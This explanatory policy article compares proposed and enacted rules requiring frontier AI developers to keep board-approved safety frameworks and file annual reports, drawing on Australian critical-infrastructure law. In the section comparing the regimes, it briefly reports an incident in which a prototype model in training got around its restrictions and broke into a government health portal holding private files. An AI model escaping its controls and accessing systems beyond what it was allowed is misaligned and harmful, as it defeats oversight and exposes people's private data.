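# Board-approved safety frameworks and annual reports for frontier AI developers

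## What a board-approved safety framework and an annual report are

Board-approved safety frameworks and annual reports are a proposed legal requirement for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each company would write a framework describing how it manages the risk that its models cause severe harm. Its board of directors, or whatever body holds final responsibility for the company, would approve the framework. Once a year, the company would report to a regulator on whether the framework was up to date, whether staff followed it and whether it worked.

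The closest existing model is Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which requires operators of electricity networks, water utilities and many other essential services to keep a written risk program and send the government a yearly report that their boards have approved. AI companies have voluntarily published safety documents since 2023, and several American states have begun to require them.

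### The document, the approval and the report

A safety framework gives outsiders commitments to check. Without one, a regulator can ask only whether a company was careful, and most companies will say they were. With one, the regulator can ask whether the company kept a written commitment, such as testing whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. These checks are more useful when the commitments are precise, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed documents from twelve developers, found commitments so vague that readers struggle to tell whether a company kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would still score only 54 percent on the paper's assessment, three times the current median.

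The record also has to stay the same, or at least change openly. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these documents across twelve revisions and checked whether the company's own account of each revision would tell a reader about the material changes. In the eight revisions that came with such an account, readers would have missed 64 percent of the material changes on a strict reading, and 30 percent on a lenient one that gives credit when the company named the kind of commitment it had altered. Across all twelve revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Google DeepMind, for instance, dropped the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The exact percentages deserve some caution because language models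 did much of the coding and only Zhu checked it by hand, but the tendency towards weakening remained when the coder was changed.

Board approval establishes who is accountable for the record. Even an excellent safety plan can be overridden to meet a launch date if the people who set the date never approved the plan. A board sits above the chief executive and owes legal duties to the company, so its approval makes the plan the responsibility of people who can fund it and stop a release. Existing documents often leave unclear who has that authority. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collects an expert panel's grades of nine AI companies, says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It also urges OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Boards also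 have a role in a recent voluntary AI accord with the White House. Six companies that signed it will aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

A published framework describes what a company intends to do, and the annual report gives the state a regular account of what it did. The company submits this report whether or not anything has gone wrong, whereas it files an incident report only after an event it has noticed. The yearly deadline also prompts the board to revisit a framework that it might otherwise approve once and forget.

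Annual reporting is slow. METR's *Published company policies*, a public index of safety frameworks, lists four versions of Anthropic's framework between February and May 2026. A report on that year would have to explain which version the company was following when, and the regulator would read it months after the models in question had gone into use.

### The basic terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Laws need a more precise definition, so they usually set a threshold for *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS often means operations per second, a measure of chip speed.) The threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP in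 California and 10²⁵ in the European Union, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff.

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach California's compute threshold, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would take just under four months. Compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, but a developer can count it before anyone has tested the model.

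A *safety framework* is a developer's written account of how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Companies also use names such as Responsible Scaling Policy and Preparedness Framework. In most of these documents, the developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests whether its models have reached it, and commits to particular safeguards if they have. OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical", for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

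METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way of updating the framework. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority add other risks, such as unlawful discrimination at scale.

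The *governing body* is the board of directors, council or equivalent that bears final responsibility for a company. An *attestation* is a formal statement by that body, or by a senior officer, that something is true, and a regulator or court can hold them to account for it. When a board attests to compliance, it makes a factual claim about the past year that could turn out to be false, whereas approving a framework means adopting a plan for the future.

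This arrangement is a form of *management-based regulation*, in which a legislature requires a company to study its own risks, write a plan and follow it. A legislature could instead prescribe a safeguard, such as a particular way of storing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or prescribe a result and let the company choose how to achieve it. California's law is management-based. It does not specify which standards or methods a framework must contain, but it requires the company to follow the framework it writes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Each violation can carry a penalty of up to one million dollars.

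The case for this approach is that developers know their models better than legislators do, and that testing methods fixed in a statute would soon be out of date. The case against it is that a company penalized for breaking its own rules has a reason to write easy ones. By Zhu's count, weakenings made up 78 percent of the changes to existing commitments in three revisions completed before California's law took effect, and 72 percent in five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made weakening more or less common.

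An *all-hazards duty* requires a company to manage every material risk to an asset, whatever its source. For a water utility, these risks include floods, hackers, a saboteur on the staff and the bankruptcy of a chemical supplier. State AI laws instead list the kinds of catastrophe that a framework must address, so a developer may lawfully leave out any other hazard.

### From voluntary frameworks to statutes

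Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East, Europe and elsewhere publicly agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. The commitments carried no penalty for companies that broke them. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a document stating the thresholds at which it would regard a risk as "intolerable" and explaining how it would stay below them. If safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to build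 up internal accountability and to provide details of their thresholds in time for the next summit, in France in early 2025.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In the most recent count, from 2026, Zhu tried to collect every public version of every such framework and again found twelve developers. Some companies without a framework have widely used models. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (the newer name of Zhipu AI), and it told Mistral to publish one.

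Companies have backed away from safety commitments even after publishing them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach their own red lines, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. There may be good reasons for this, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But the Seoul promise was meant to hold even when keeping it puts a company at a disadvantage, and because the promise is voluntary, nobody outside the company can enforce it.

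California's governor then signed the first statute in September 2025, New York's governor signed another that December, and Illinois approved a third in 2026. In Europe, signatories to a code of practice under the EU's AI Act commit to adopting a safety and security framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, compared nine texts, including state laws and bills, the European code and the Seoul commitments. Four obligations appear in all nine: to have a framework, to publish at least part of it, to assess risks and to reduce them. Approval by a governing body and a yearly report to the state are not among the four. Lawmakers therefore largely agree on requiring a framework, but much less on who must approve it and how often developers must report on it.

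### The comparison with critical infrastructure

Infrastructure law is the natural place to look for the missing parts because it addresses a similar problem. The operator of a power network knows its equipment far better than any official, no two networks are alike, and most of the damage from a failure falls on people who had no say in how the network was run. Much the same is true of a frontier developer. The analogy is weaker when it comes to the harm each kind of law is meant to prevent. Infrastructure law mainly guards against threats to the asset that could interrupt service, while AI law mostly deals with harm the model does to others, which can be great even when the model runs exactly as its operator intended. These concerns overlap when someone steals a model's weights, but they differ in many other cases. Australia is about to have both kinds of law. On 10 November 2026 its government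 announced that frontier AI companies would have to maintain and publish safety and security frameworks. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six obligations from the announcement, which include neither board approval nor an annual report, although the country's infrastructure operators already submit a yearly report approved by their boards.

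The framework, the board's approval and the annual report should be judged separately, because each may add safety against different hazards. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model, still in training, got around its restrictions and broke into a section of an Australian government health portal that held private files. OpenAI told the government in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A framework might have helped if it covered models still in training. Board approval might have helped if the directors had asked what such a model could reach on the internet. An annual report could easily have arrived later than OpenAI's message. Against a different hazard, such as a slow decline in the quality of safety testing, the annual report might well help more than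 the framework or the approval.

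## Working out who is covered and what the AI laws require

None of the three American state laws on frontier AI requires a board to approve its company's safety framework or vouch for it in a yearly report. The European Union's code of practice goes further by having boards oversee the company's risk management, but it does not require them to approve the framework. All of these regimes call for a written framework, but they differ considerably on which companies have to write one.

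### Who the American state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These definitions are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the Californian act, and appear almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

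New York adopted this definition later, through an amendment. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original RAISE bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment that replaced much of the text with California's. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed that state's act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The three acts are now similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a single template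 with local additions.

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains the revenue test as a way to focus compliance on the largest AI companies. A smaller frontier developer doesn't need a framework, but it must still publish basic facts about each model it releases, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

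The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks). A model can pass the threshold months after its original training run ended. In California and New York, a company also becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold, so it can't wait until the run is complete to meet its duties.

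At least one model had passed 10²⁶ operations by early 2025, though some commentators still claim that none has. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates training compute from public evidence, puts xAI's Grok 3, released that February, at between 4 and 5 × 10²⁶ operations and Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶. Companies seldom publish these figures, and an outside estimate could easily put a model close to the threshold on the wrong side of it.

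New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities in the state doing academic research. A large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, and the state must publish a list of the companies that have filed. Illinois will have the same filing and publication rules from 1 January 2027. California has no such list, so outsiders have to work out who is covered there from what they know of a company's revenue and compute.

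### What the state laws require of a large developer

A large frontier developer in California must write a framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters. Four concern preparing a model for release: the capability thresholds that signal a catastrophic risk, the safeguards for models that reach them, the review of both before deployment or extensive internal use, and the role of outside assessors. Another three are the security of unreleased weights, the handling of critical safety incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the controls on it. The company must also explain how it uses recognised standards, what prompts it to update the framework, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff follow the framework.

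New York lists the same ten matters with one change of wording. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each matter, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The difference could matter in court, because a paragraph of general intentions is enough to describe an approach but is hardly a detailed description of how the company handles a matter. Illinois follows California's wording, and its duty to have a framework starts on 1 January 2028. A company that writes one document for all three states will have to meet New York's standard.

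Each act requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. If the review leads to no change, the company doesn't have to publish its findings or send them to anyone, so outsiders can't tell whether the review was thorough. The acts also don't define a material change, so the company makes the first judgement about what needs explaining. Zhu compared successive frameworks and found that the companies' own accounts of their revisions left out many of the material changes, which gives some reason for concern.

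The acts allow a company to redact what it publishes in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The main evidence that a company followed its framework is its *transparency report*, which it publishes by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. This is the closest public equivalent to a report on the company's performance, but it covers one model at the moment of release. The company doesn't need to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps for its own use, but it must periodically send the state a summary of any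 assessment of the risks from internal use.

The AI laws barely involve boards. The requirement to describe internal governance comes closest to involving them, but a company could meet it by explaining that its directors vote on every revision of the framework or by describing a committee of employees who answer to the chief executive. New York's act gives directors no role. In Illinois, directors receive a quarterly briefing on the concerns that safety staff have raised through an anonymous internal channel, but a director whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing doesn't see that complaint. California's whistleblower provisions include a similar briefing. These briefings may well make it harder for a board to claim later that it didn't know about the concerns, but the laws don't require any decision about the framework to go before the directors.

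The acts do create some recurring documents that are easy to mistake for an annual report:

- The disclosure statement, which a company renews every year in Illinois and every two years in New York, identifies its names, addresses, owners and contact persons. The agencies may prescribe further contents, but the acts themselves list nothing about safety.
- California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report from January 2027. The state writes it, and it contains anonymised information about incidents across the industry.
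- Illinois requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. This does examine whether the company complied, but the lead auditor signs it and the board need not endorse it.

New York could require more of AI developers without a new statute. The New York State Senate text authorises the responsible office within the Department of Financial Services to consider additional reporting requirements, including one that companies send it their frameworks. The department already collects yearly compliance filings from banks and insurers under its cybersecurity rules, so a similar filing for AI developers would be familiar work. It is less clear whether the office could also require board approval, because its power covers reporting, publication and rules that implement the act, and the act leaves internal governance to the company.

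All three acts forbid large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about compliance with their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule covers only what a company chooses to say, so a company can avoid the risk by saying very little. A yearly attestation would still be useful because it would require the board to state whether the company had complied, even in a year when its lawyers would prefer silence.

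### The role of the management body in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses *systemic risk*, meaning risk serious enough to affect the EU market or society at large. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

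The Act obliges providers of such models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't require a safety framework. The framework comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts drafted and companies can choose whether to sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

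A signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. The company publishes a summarised version only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. This is the reverse of the approach in the American states, where the public version comes first and the regulator may never receive a fuller one.

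At least every twelve months after it puts a model on the market, a signatory must also assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed the framework, including any departures and the reasons for them. This is broader than the yearly review in the state laws, which covers only the document, not the company's conduct. The Code's assessment includes much of what a good annual report would, but the Code does not require the board to attest that the assessment is true.

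The Code's provisions on the *management body* need some care, because the term covers two groups of people. In its supervisory function the management body oversees the company, as the non-executive directors of an American company do. In its executive function it runs the company. The Code names four responsibilities for systemic risk and explains how a company can allocate them so that regulators will presume it has done so properly:

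1. *Oversight* of the whole risk management process goes to a committee of the supervisory body, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. In a smaller company, a single member of the supervisory body may take it on.
2. *Ownership* of the risks goes to executives who run the activities that create them, for example the head of research.
3. *Support and monitoring* goes to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities.
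4. *Assurance* goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the supervisory body or its equivalent whether the process is adequate.

The management body must also oversee how the company allocates resources to the people who hold these responsibilities.

This goes well beyond the American requirement to describe internal governance. It separates the executives who want to release a model from the executive who monitors the risk, and it gives directors a source of information besides the management team. But it doesn't require directors to approve the framework. The Code sets deadlines for "confirming" a framework without reserving that step for the supervisory body, so a risk committee could diligently oversee the process for years without ever voting on the document. A committee with this much responsibility would probably ask for a vote. If it didn't, and the framework turned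 out to be poor, the directors could say that they had supervised the process and that someone else had chosen the thresholds.

### The proposals from Australia and Anthropic

On 10 November 2026, Australia announced six duties for frontier AI companies, including maintaining and publishing a safety framework. The companies would also have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, notify the government rapidly of incidents, and respond as standards and rules change. The duties would form part of the Australian Standards for AI, which also set expectations for data centres, according to Austrade's *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*.

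The announcement included no draft legislation or threshold for coverage. The government describes frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the edge of current capability. Piper Alderman lists compute, capability and revenue among the tests the government might adopt. The firm also notes that nobody yet knows whether the penalties will apply to directors or senior officers. Such penalties would give boards a strong reason to read the framework even if the law didn't require them to approve it.

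Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters on the day of the announcement that the government was still writing the legislation (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). The government had set no date for introducing the legislation (EconoTimes, 2026, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*). A parliamentary committee has since published a final report with 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for incident reports and evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. As of 2 December, the reforms were still proposals that would need further legislative and regulatory steps (Piper Alderman, 2026, *Australia’s AI Inquiry*).

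Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), an outline for lawmakers and not a drafted bill, suggests covering companies above a cutoff of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. These companies would publish a framework and certify that they were complying with it, and a false statement about compliance would be unlawful. The certificate is a step towards an attestation, but the outline doesn't call for a yearly report or specify who in the company would sign the certificate.

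The table sets out the answers for each regime.

| Regime | Who must have a framework | Written and published? | Approved by the governing body? | Annual report by the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | Yes | No, but it must describe internal governance | No, only a yearly review |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | Yes, in detail | No, as in California | No, only a yearly review |
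| Illinois, SB 315 (framework from 1 January 2028) | As in California | Yes | No, as in California | No, but a yearly review and an independent audit |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories with models presumed to pose systemic risk, normally above 10²⁵ FLOP | Written, with a summary published where necessary | No, but a board committee or independent body oversees risk management | No, but an assessment of the framework at least every 12 months |
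| Australia, proposed standards | Undecided | Yes | Not among the announced duties | Not among the announced duties |
| Anthropic's 2025 outline | Companies above about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending | Yes | Not specified | No, but the company certifies compliance |

### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies offer their models in all of these places. Ash trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $800 million a year. Birch trained one with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $90 million. Cedar trained one with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and earns $2 billion.

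Ash exceeds both American thresholds. It must already publish a framework in California, and must do the same in New York from January 2027 and in Illinois from January 2028, when its first yearly audit in Illinois is also due. The EU's AI Act also applies to Ash, because its model is at twenty times the European threshold.

Birch has used 50% more compute than Ash, but no American state requires it to have a framework. It is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it has to publish basic facts about its model and report critical safety incidents. An acquisition could quickly change its status. If a company with $500 million in revenue bought control of Birch, the two companies' revenues would count together. A minority investment would not normally have this effect, because the acts define affiliates by control. If Birch grew on its own and earned $600 million in 2027, it would become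 a large developer at the start of 2028. The EU's rules already apply to Birch regardless of its revenue, although it may be small enough for the Code to let one director take on the oversight.

Cedar is the richest of the three, but none of the state laws cover it because its model is a fifth below their compute threshold. If Cedar used more than 2 × 10²⁵ additional operations for reinforcement learning on the same model, it would cross that threshold and immediately become a large frontier developer. The model is already at eight times the European threshold.

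Anthropic's outline would cover Ash and Cedar, but Birch only if the company spent around $1 billion a year. Nobody can yet say which of them Australia's standards would cover.

### Thresholds on the model and on the company

A developer can calculate compute in advance, so it can prepare its framework before the model exists. Compute is also somewhat related to danger, since more compute has generally produced more capable models.

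Training compute is only loosely connected to capability, and the connection weakens as training methods improve. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the more capable model. A fixed compute threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model that a company trained efficiently, while covering an older one that competitors have overtaken. The EU deals with this by setting a low threshold and allowing exceptions for models above and below it. The drawbacks are that more companies have to deal with the regulator and that coverage sometimes depends on an official's judgement.

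A company-level threshold suits other parts of the duty better. A board approves one framework for the whole company, and the same security staff usually protect all of its models. Revenue can also be reassessed every year, as an annual duty requires, whereas a company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer under the California and New York definitions even if it never trains another. A revenue test also spares small companies the cost of compliance.

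But revenue measures what a company sells, which can be very different from what it builds, as Birch shows. On a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, its training run would take about 83 million chip-hours. At an illustrative two dollars an hour, that would cost $167 million, nearly twice Birch's annual revenue, so investors must have paid for much of it. A company in this position has a powerful model and urgently needs to earn money from it, which doesn't justify excusing it from writing down its safety plans. According to the act's findings, California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but Birch, though small, isn't behind the frontier. The legislature also accepted in the findings that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

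New York's original test would have handled Birch better. Birch's training run costs more than $100 million in compute, so the act would have covered its model despite the company's low revenue. A spending test also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't easily check spending, a company that owns its chips may record a lower cost than one that rents them, and the same sum buys a more capable model as computing gets cheaper.

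California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, the department must consider whether developers can tell early and easily if they are covered, whether outsiders can verify it, and how other governments set their thresholds. A revenue threshold is simple to apply, while a compute threshold lets developers know early if they are covered. Outsiders can't easily verify either figure when the company is private.

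It makes sense for a duty that involves board approval and an annual report to use both kinds of threshold. A compute threshold would identify the companies that build frontier models, and a company test would determine how much each of them must do. Revenue alone is a poor choice for the company test. A company could instead qualify through either high revenue or high spending on compute, which would cover Birch but not a university laboratory or a start-up that adapts other people's models. Cedar would still not be covered in America. Covering it would require a lower compute threshold or a power to designate particular models, both of which the EU has.

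## How the all-hazards duty for critical infrastructure works

Australian infrastructure law places duties on the company responsible for an asset, such as a power station or a water network. The company must write a risk program, follow it, review it and keep it up to date. It must also submit a yearly report that its governing body has approved. The law does not require the governing body to approve the program itself, although some commentary says it does.

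### Who has the duty

Part 2A of the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2018, as it stood on 4 June 2026) places the duties on the *responsible entity* for an asset. The Act specifies this entity for each class of asset. It is generally the company that owns, operates or has legal responsibility for the asset, but rules made under the Act can name a different company.

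The Act describes broad classes of asset, and one set of rules narrows each class by setting thresholds. The Department of Home Affairs' *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026), a consultation paper from the ministry that administers the Act, gives the example of electricity generation, where the thresholds refer to installed capacity and connection to a wholesale market. A second set of rules, the Federal Register of Legislation's *Security of Critical Infrastructure (Critical infrastructure risk management program) Rules (LIN 23/006)* (2023), specifies which assets need a risk program. It lists thirteen classes: electricity, gas, liquid fuel, energy market operators, water, broadcasting, domain names, data storage or processing, food and grocery, freight infrastructure, freight services, certain hospitals and some financial market infrastructure.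 A company's program duties begin six months after an asset first becomes critical.

Some operators are exempt because another listed law already covers them or because they hold a high-level government certificate for data hosting. They must still send a yearly report, approved by their governing body, that gives the reason for the exemption and describes any hazard that had a significant impact on the asset. A frontier developer would come under Part 2A only if it were responsible for a listed asset, such as a large data centre, and its program would then deal with risks to that asset.

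### Finding the material risks

The responsible entity must identify each hazard that poses a material risk of a *relevant impact*, meaning an effect on the asset's availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality. To decide whether a risk is material, the entity must consider both how likely the hazard is and how large its impact would be.

The operator does most of this weighing itself, but the Rules name some risks that count as material for everyone:

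- a stoppage or major slowdown of the asset for an unmanageable period
- a substantive loss of access to a critical component, or manipulation of it, whether deliberate or accidental
- interference with the computer systems that the asset needs in order to function
- storing, sending or processing sensitive operational information, such as layout diagrams, outside Australia
- remote access to the systems that control or monitor the asset
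- an impact on the system that stores business-critical data.

The first item covers a long stoppage from any cause, so an operator has to identify everything that might lead to one. This is much of what makes the duty an all-hazards one.

The Rules group the hazards under four headings. Under *cyber and information security*, a city water utility's program, for example, must deal with people who misuse or take control of its computer systems, with or without permission to access them. This covers both an outsider who breaks into the system that doses the water with chlorine and an engineer who uses a valid login to copy the network plans.

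*Personnel* hazards come from critical workers who damage the asset through malice or negligence. The utility must identify its critical workers, assess whether each is suitable, and give only the suitable ones access to critical components. It must also manage the risks that arise when employees and contractors leave. Under the 2023 Rules, it may assess workers through AusCheck, the government's background-checking scheme, or by another method.

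*Supply chain* hazards include a supplier misusing privileged access to the asset, a disruption at a supplier, and the failure of other companies' assets on which the utility depends. The definition also covers over-reliance on particular suppliers, so if a single factory makes all the utility's chlorine, the program has to address that dependence even if the factory is honest and well run.

Under *physical security and natural hazards*, the utility must control access to critical components, respond to intrusions and test whether its security arrangements work. The natural hazards include fire, flood, heatwave, earthquake, space weather and pandemics.

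The Rules require the company to establish the processes just described, but for many other written details it need only "have regard to" whether the program includes them when it adopts, reviews or changes the document. These details include lists of major suppliers and critical workers, the asset's links with other critical assets, and the positions responsible for keeping the program current. A utility that left out its list of suppliers would not automatically be in breach if it had properly considered the matter.

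### How much the operator must do

Once the company has found a material risk, it must minimise or eliminate the risk "so far as it is reasonably practicable to do so", and it must mitigate the impact to the same standard if the hazard occurs anyway. Australian workplace safety law uses the same phrase, where it means weighing how likely and how serious a harm is against the availability and cost of precautions. The water utility can't prevent a flood, but it can raise the electrical equipment in its pumping stations and keep spare parts on higher ground, and it would need a good reason to do neither.

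This standard suits a duty that covers very different assets, but it makes compliance hard to judge from outside. Two utilities on the same river could reasonably spend different amounts on flood protection and both comply. Under the Act, the rules may specify actions that will count as enough for a particular hazard, which can reduce the uncertainty.

Cyber security has firmer benchmarks. The program must provide for compliance with one of five published frameworks, or with an equivalent:

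1. the Australian version of ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security
2. the Essential Eight, a set of basic protections from the Australian Signals Directorate, at maturity level one
3. the cybersecurity framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology
4. the US Department of Energy's Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model, at its first level
5. the Australian energy sector's own cyber framework, at its first security profile.

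Operators had an extra year to comply with the cyber requirements, until August 2024 for existing assets. Three of the five options require only the lowest level of the relevant framework. The Rules set no comparable benchmark for the other headings, so a regulator can check a utility's cyber controls against a published list but must judge its supply chain planning largely on its merits.

The company must review its program "on a regular basis" and take all reasonable steps to keep it up to date. The Act sets no minimum interval between reviews, so the Australian law is looser on this point than the American AI laws, which require a yearly review.

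Each failure to adopt, follow, review or update the program can bring a civil penalty of up to 200 penalty units. A penalty unit is a sum that the Australian government adjusts for inflation, and it was worth A$330 in 2025. A court can order a company to pay up to five times the stated maximum, which comes to A$330,000, well below California's maximum for a frontier developer.

Officials can also intervene before anything goes wrong. If a program has a deficiency that poses a material risk to national security, defence, or social or economic stability, an official may direct the company to correct it. The official must first give the company 14 days to respond, and then at least 14 days to make the change. Disobeying the direction carries a higher maximum penalty of 250 units.

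### What the annual report contains

The Australian financial year normally ends on 30 June, and section 30AG gives the company 90 days after that to report, which makes the deadline 28 September. The report goes to the regulator responsible for the asset's security or, where there is none, to the Secretary of the Department of Home Affairs. It must state:

- whether the program was up to date at the end of the financial year
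- which hazards, if any, had a significant relevant impact on the asset during the year, how effective the program was in mitigating that impact, and how the company changed the program as a result
- what any direction to correct a serious deficiency required, and how the company changed the program in response
- for critical telecommunications assets, which changes the company notified to the government, what risks the government advised it of, and how well its measures against them worked.

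The report must be in a form that the Secretary approves. If the company has a board, council or other governing body, that body must approve the report. A company that fails to file a proper report can face a penalty of up to 150 penalty units.

No item on this list directly requires the company to report whether it followed its program. If staff ignored an up-to-date program, the company could still truthfully report that it was current. The company also has to evaluate the program's effectiveness only after a hazard has had a significant impact. In a year without such an impact, the report might contain little more than a statement that the program is up to date, and a weak flood barrier could go unmentioned until after a flood. A report on an AI safety framework would need to state both whether the developer followed the framework and how effective it was, because a developer may go years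 without a catastrophe while its testing gets worse.

The Department of Home Affairs' *Approval of Responsible Entity Risk Management Program Annual Report*, a consultation draft of the reporting form, goes somewhat further than the Act. It invites the company to describe its approach to managing risk, and it gives unimplemented safeguards and significant gaps in controls as examples of why a program might not be up to date. The report would therefore include some failures to follow the program. But the company doesn't have to attach the program, so an official who reads the form can't compare the two. In front of a witness, a representative of the governing body signs a statement that approves the report but doesn't attest that its contents are true.

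A company's report is not admissible as evidence against it in civil penalty proceedings under the Act. This makes it safer for the company to be candid about its failures, but a regulator who learns of a breach from the report has to prove the breach with other evidence.

### Whether the governing body must approve the program

Law firms have described the board's role differently. Gilbert + Tobin's *SOCI critical infrastructure risk management program rules now registered* says the board must sign off the program, while Maddocks' *Annual reporting requirements for your critical infrastructure risk management program* describes board approval of the annual report. Section 30AG of the Act, as published on the Federal Register of Legislation, requires the governing body to approve the report. Section 30AC requires "the entity" to adopt and maintain the program, and no other provision in Part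 2A gives the governing body a role in approving it. The Department of Home Affairs' consultation paper also found no clear statutory requirement for the governing body, or any sufficiently senior decision-maker, to approve the program.

A company could lawfully let its head of security adopt the program and show the directors only the reporting form. A careful board would still want to read the program before approving a statement that it was current, and some boards surely vote on the program itself as good practice.

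A law that made boards approve AI safety frameworks would therefore require more of them than the Australian infrastructure model does. Directors who approve the program as well as the report have to decide how much risk the company will accept and how much it will spend on reducing it. Australian practice is a precedent for an annual report from the board, but it offers much less support for having the board approve the program.

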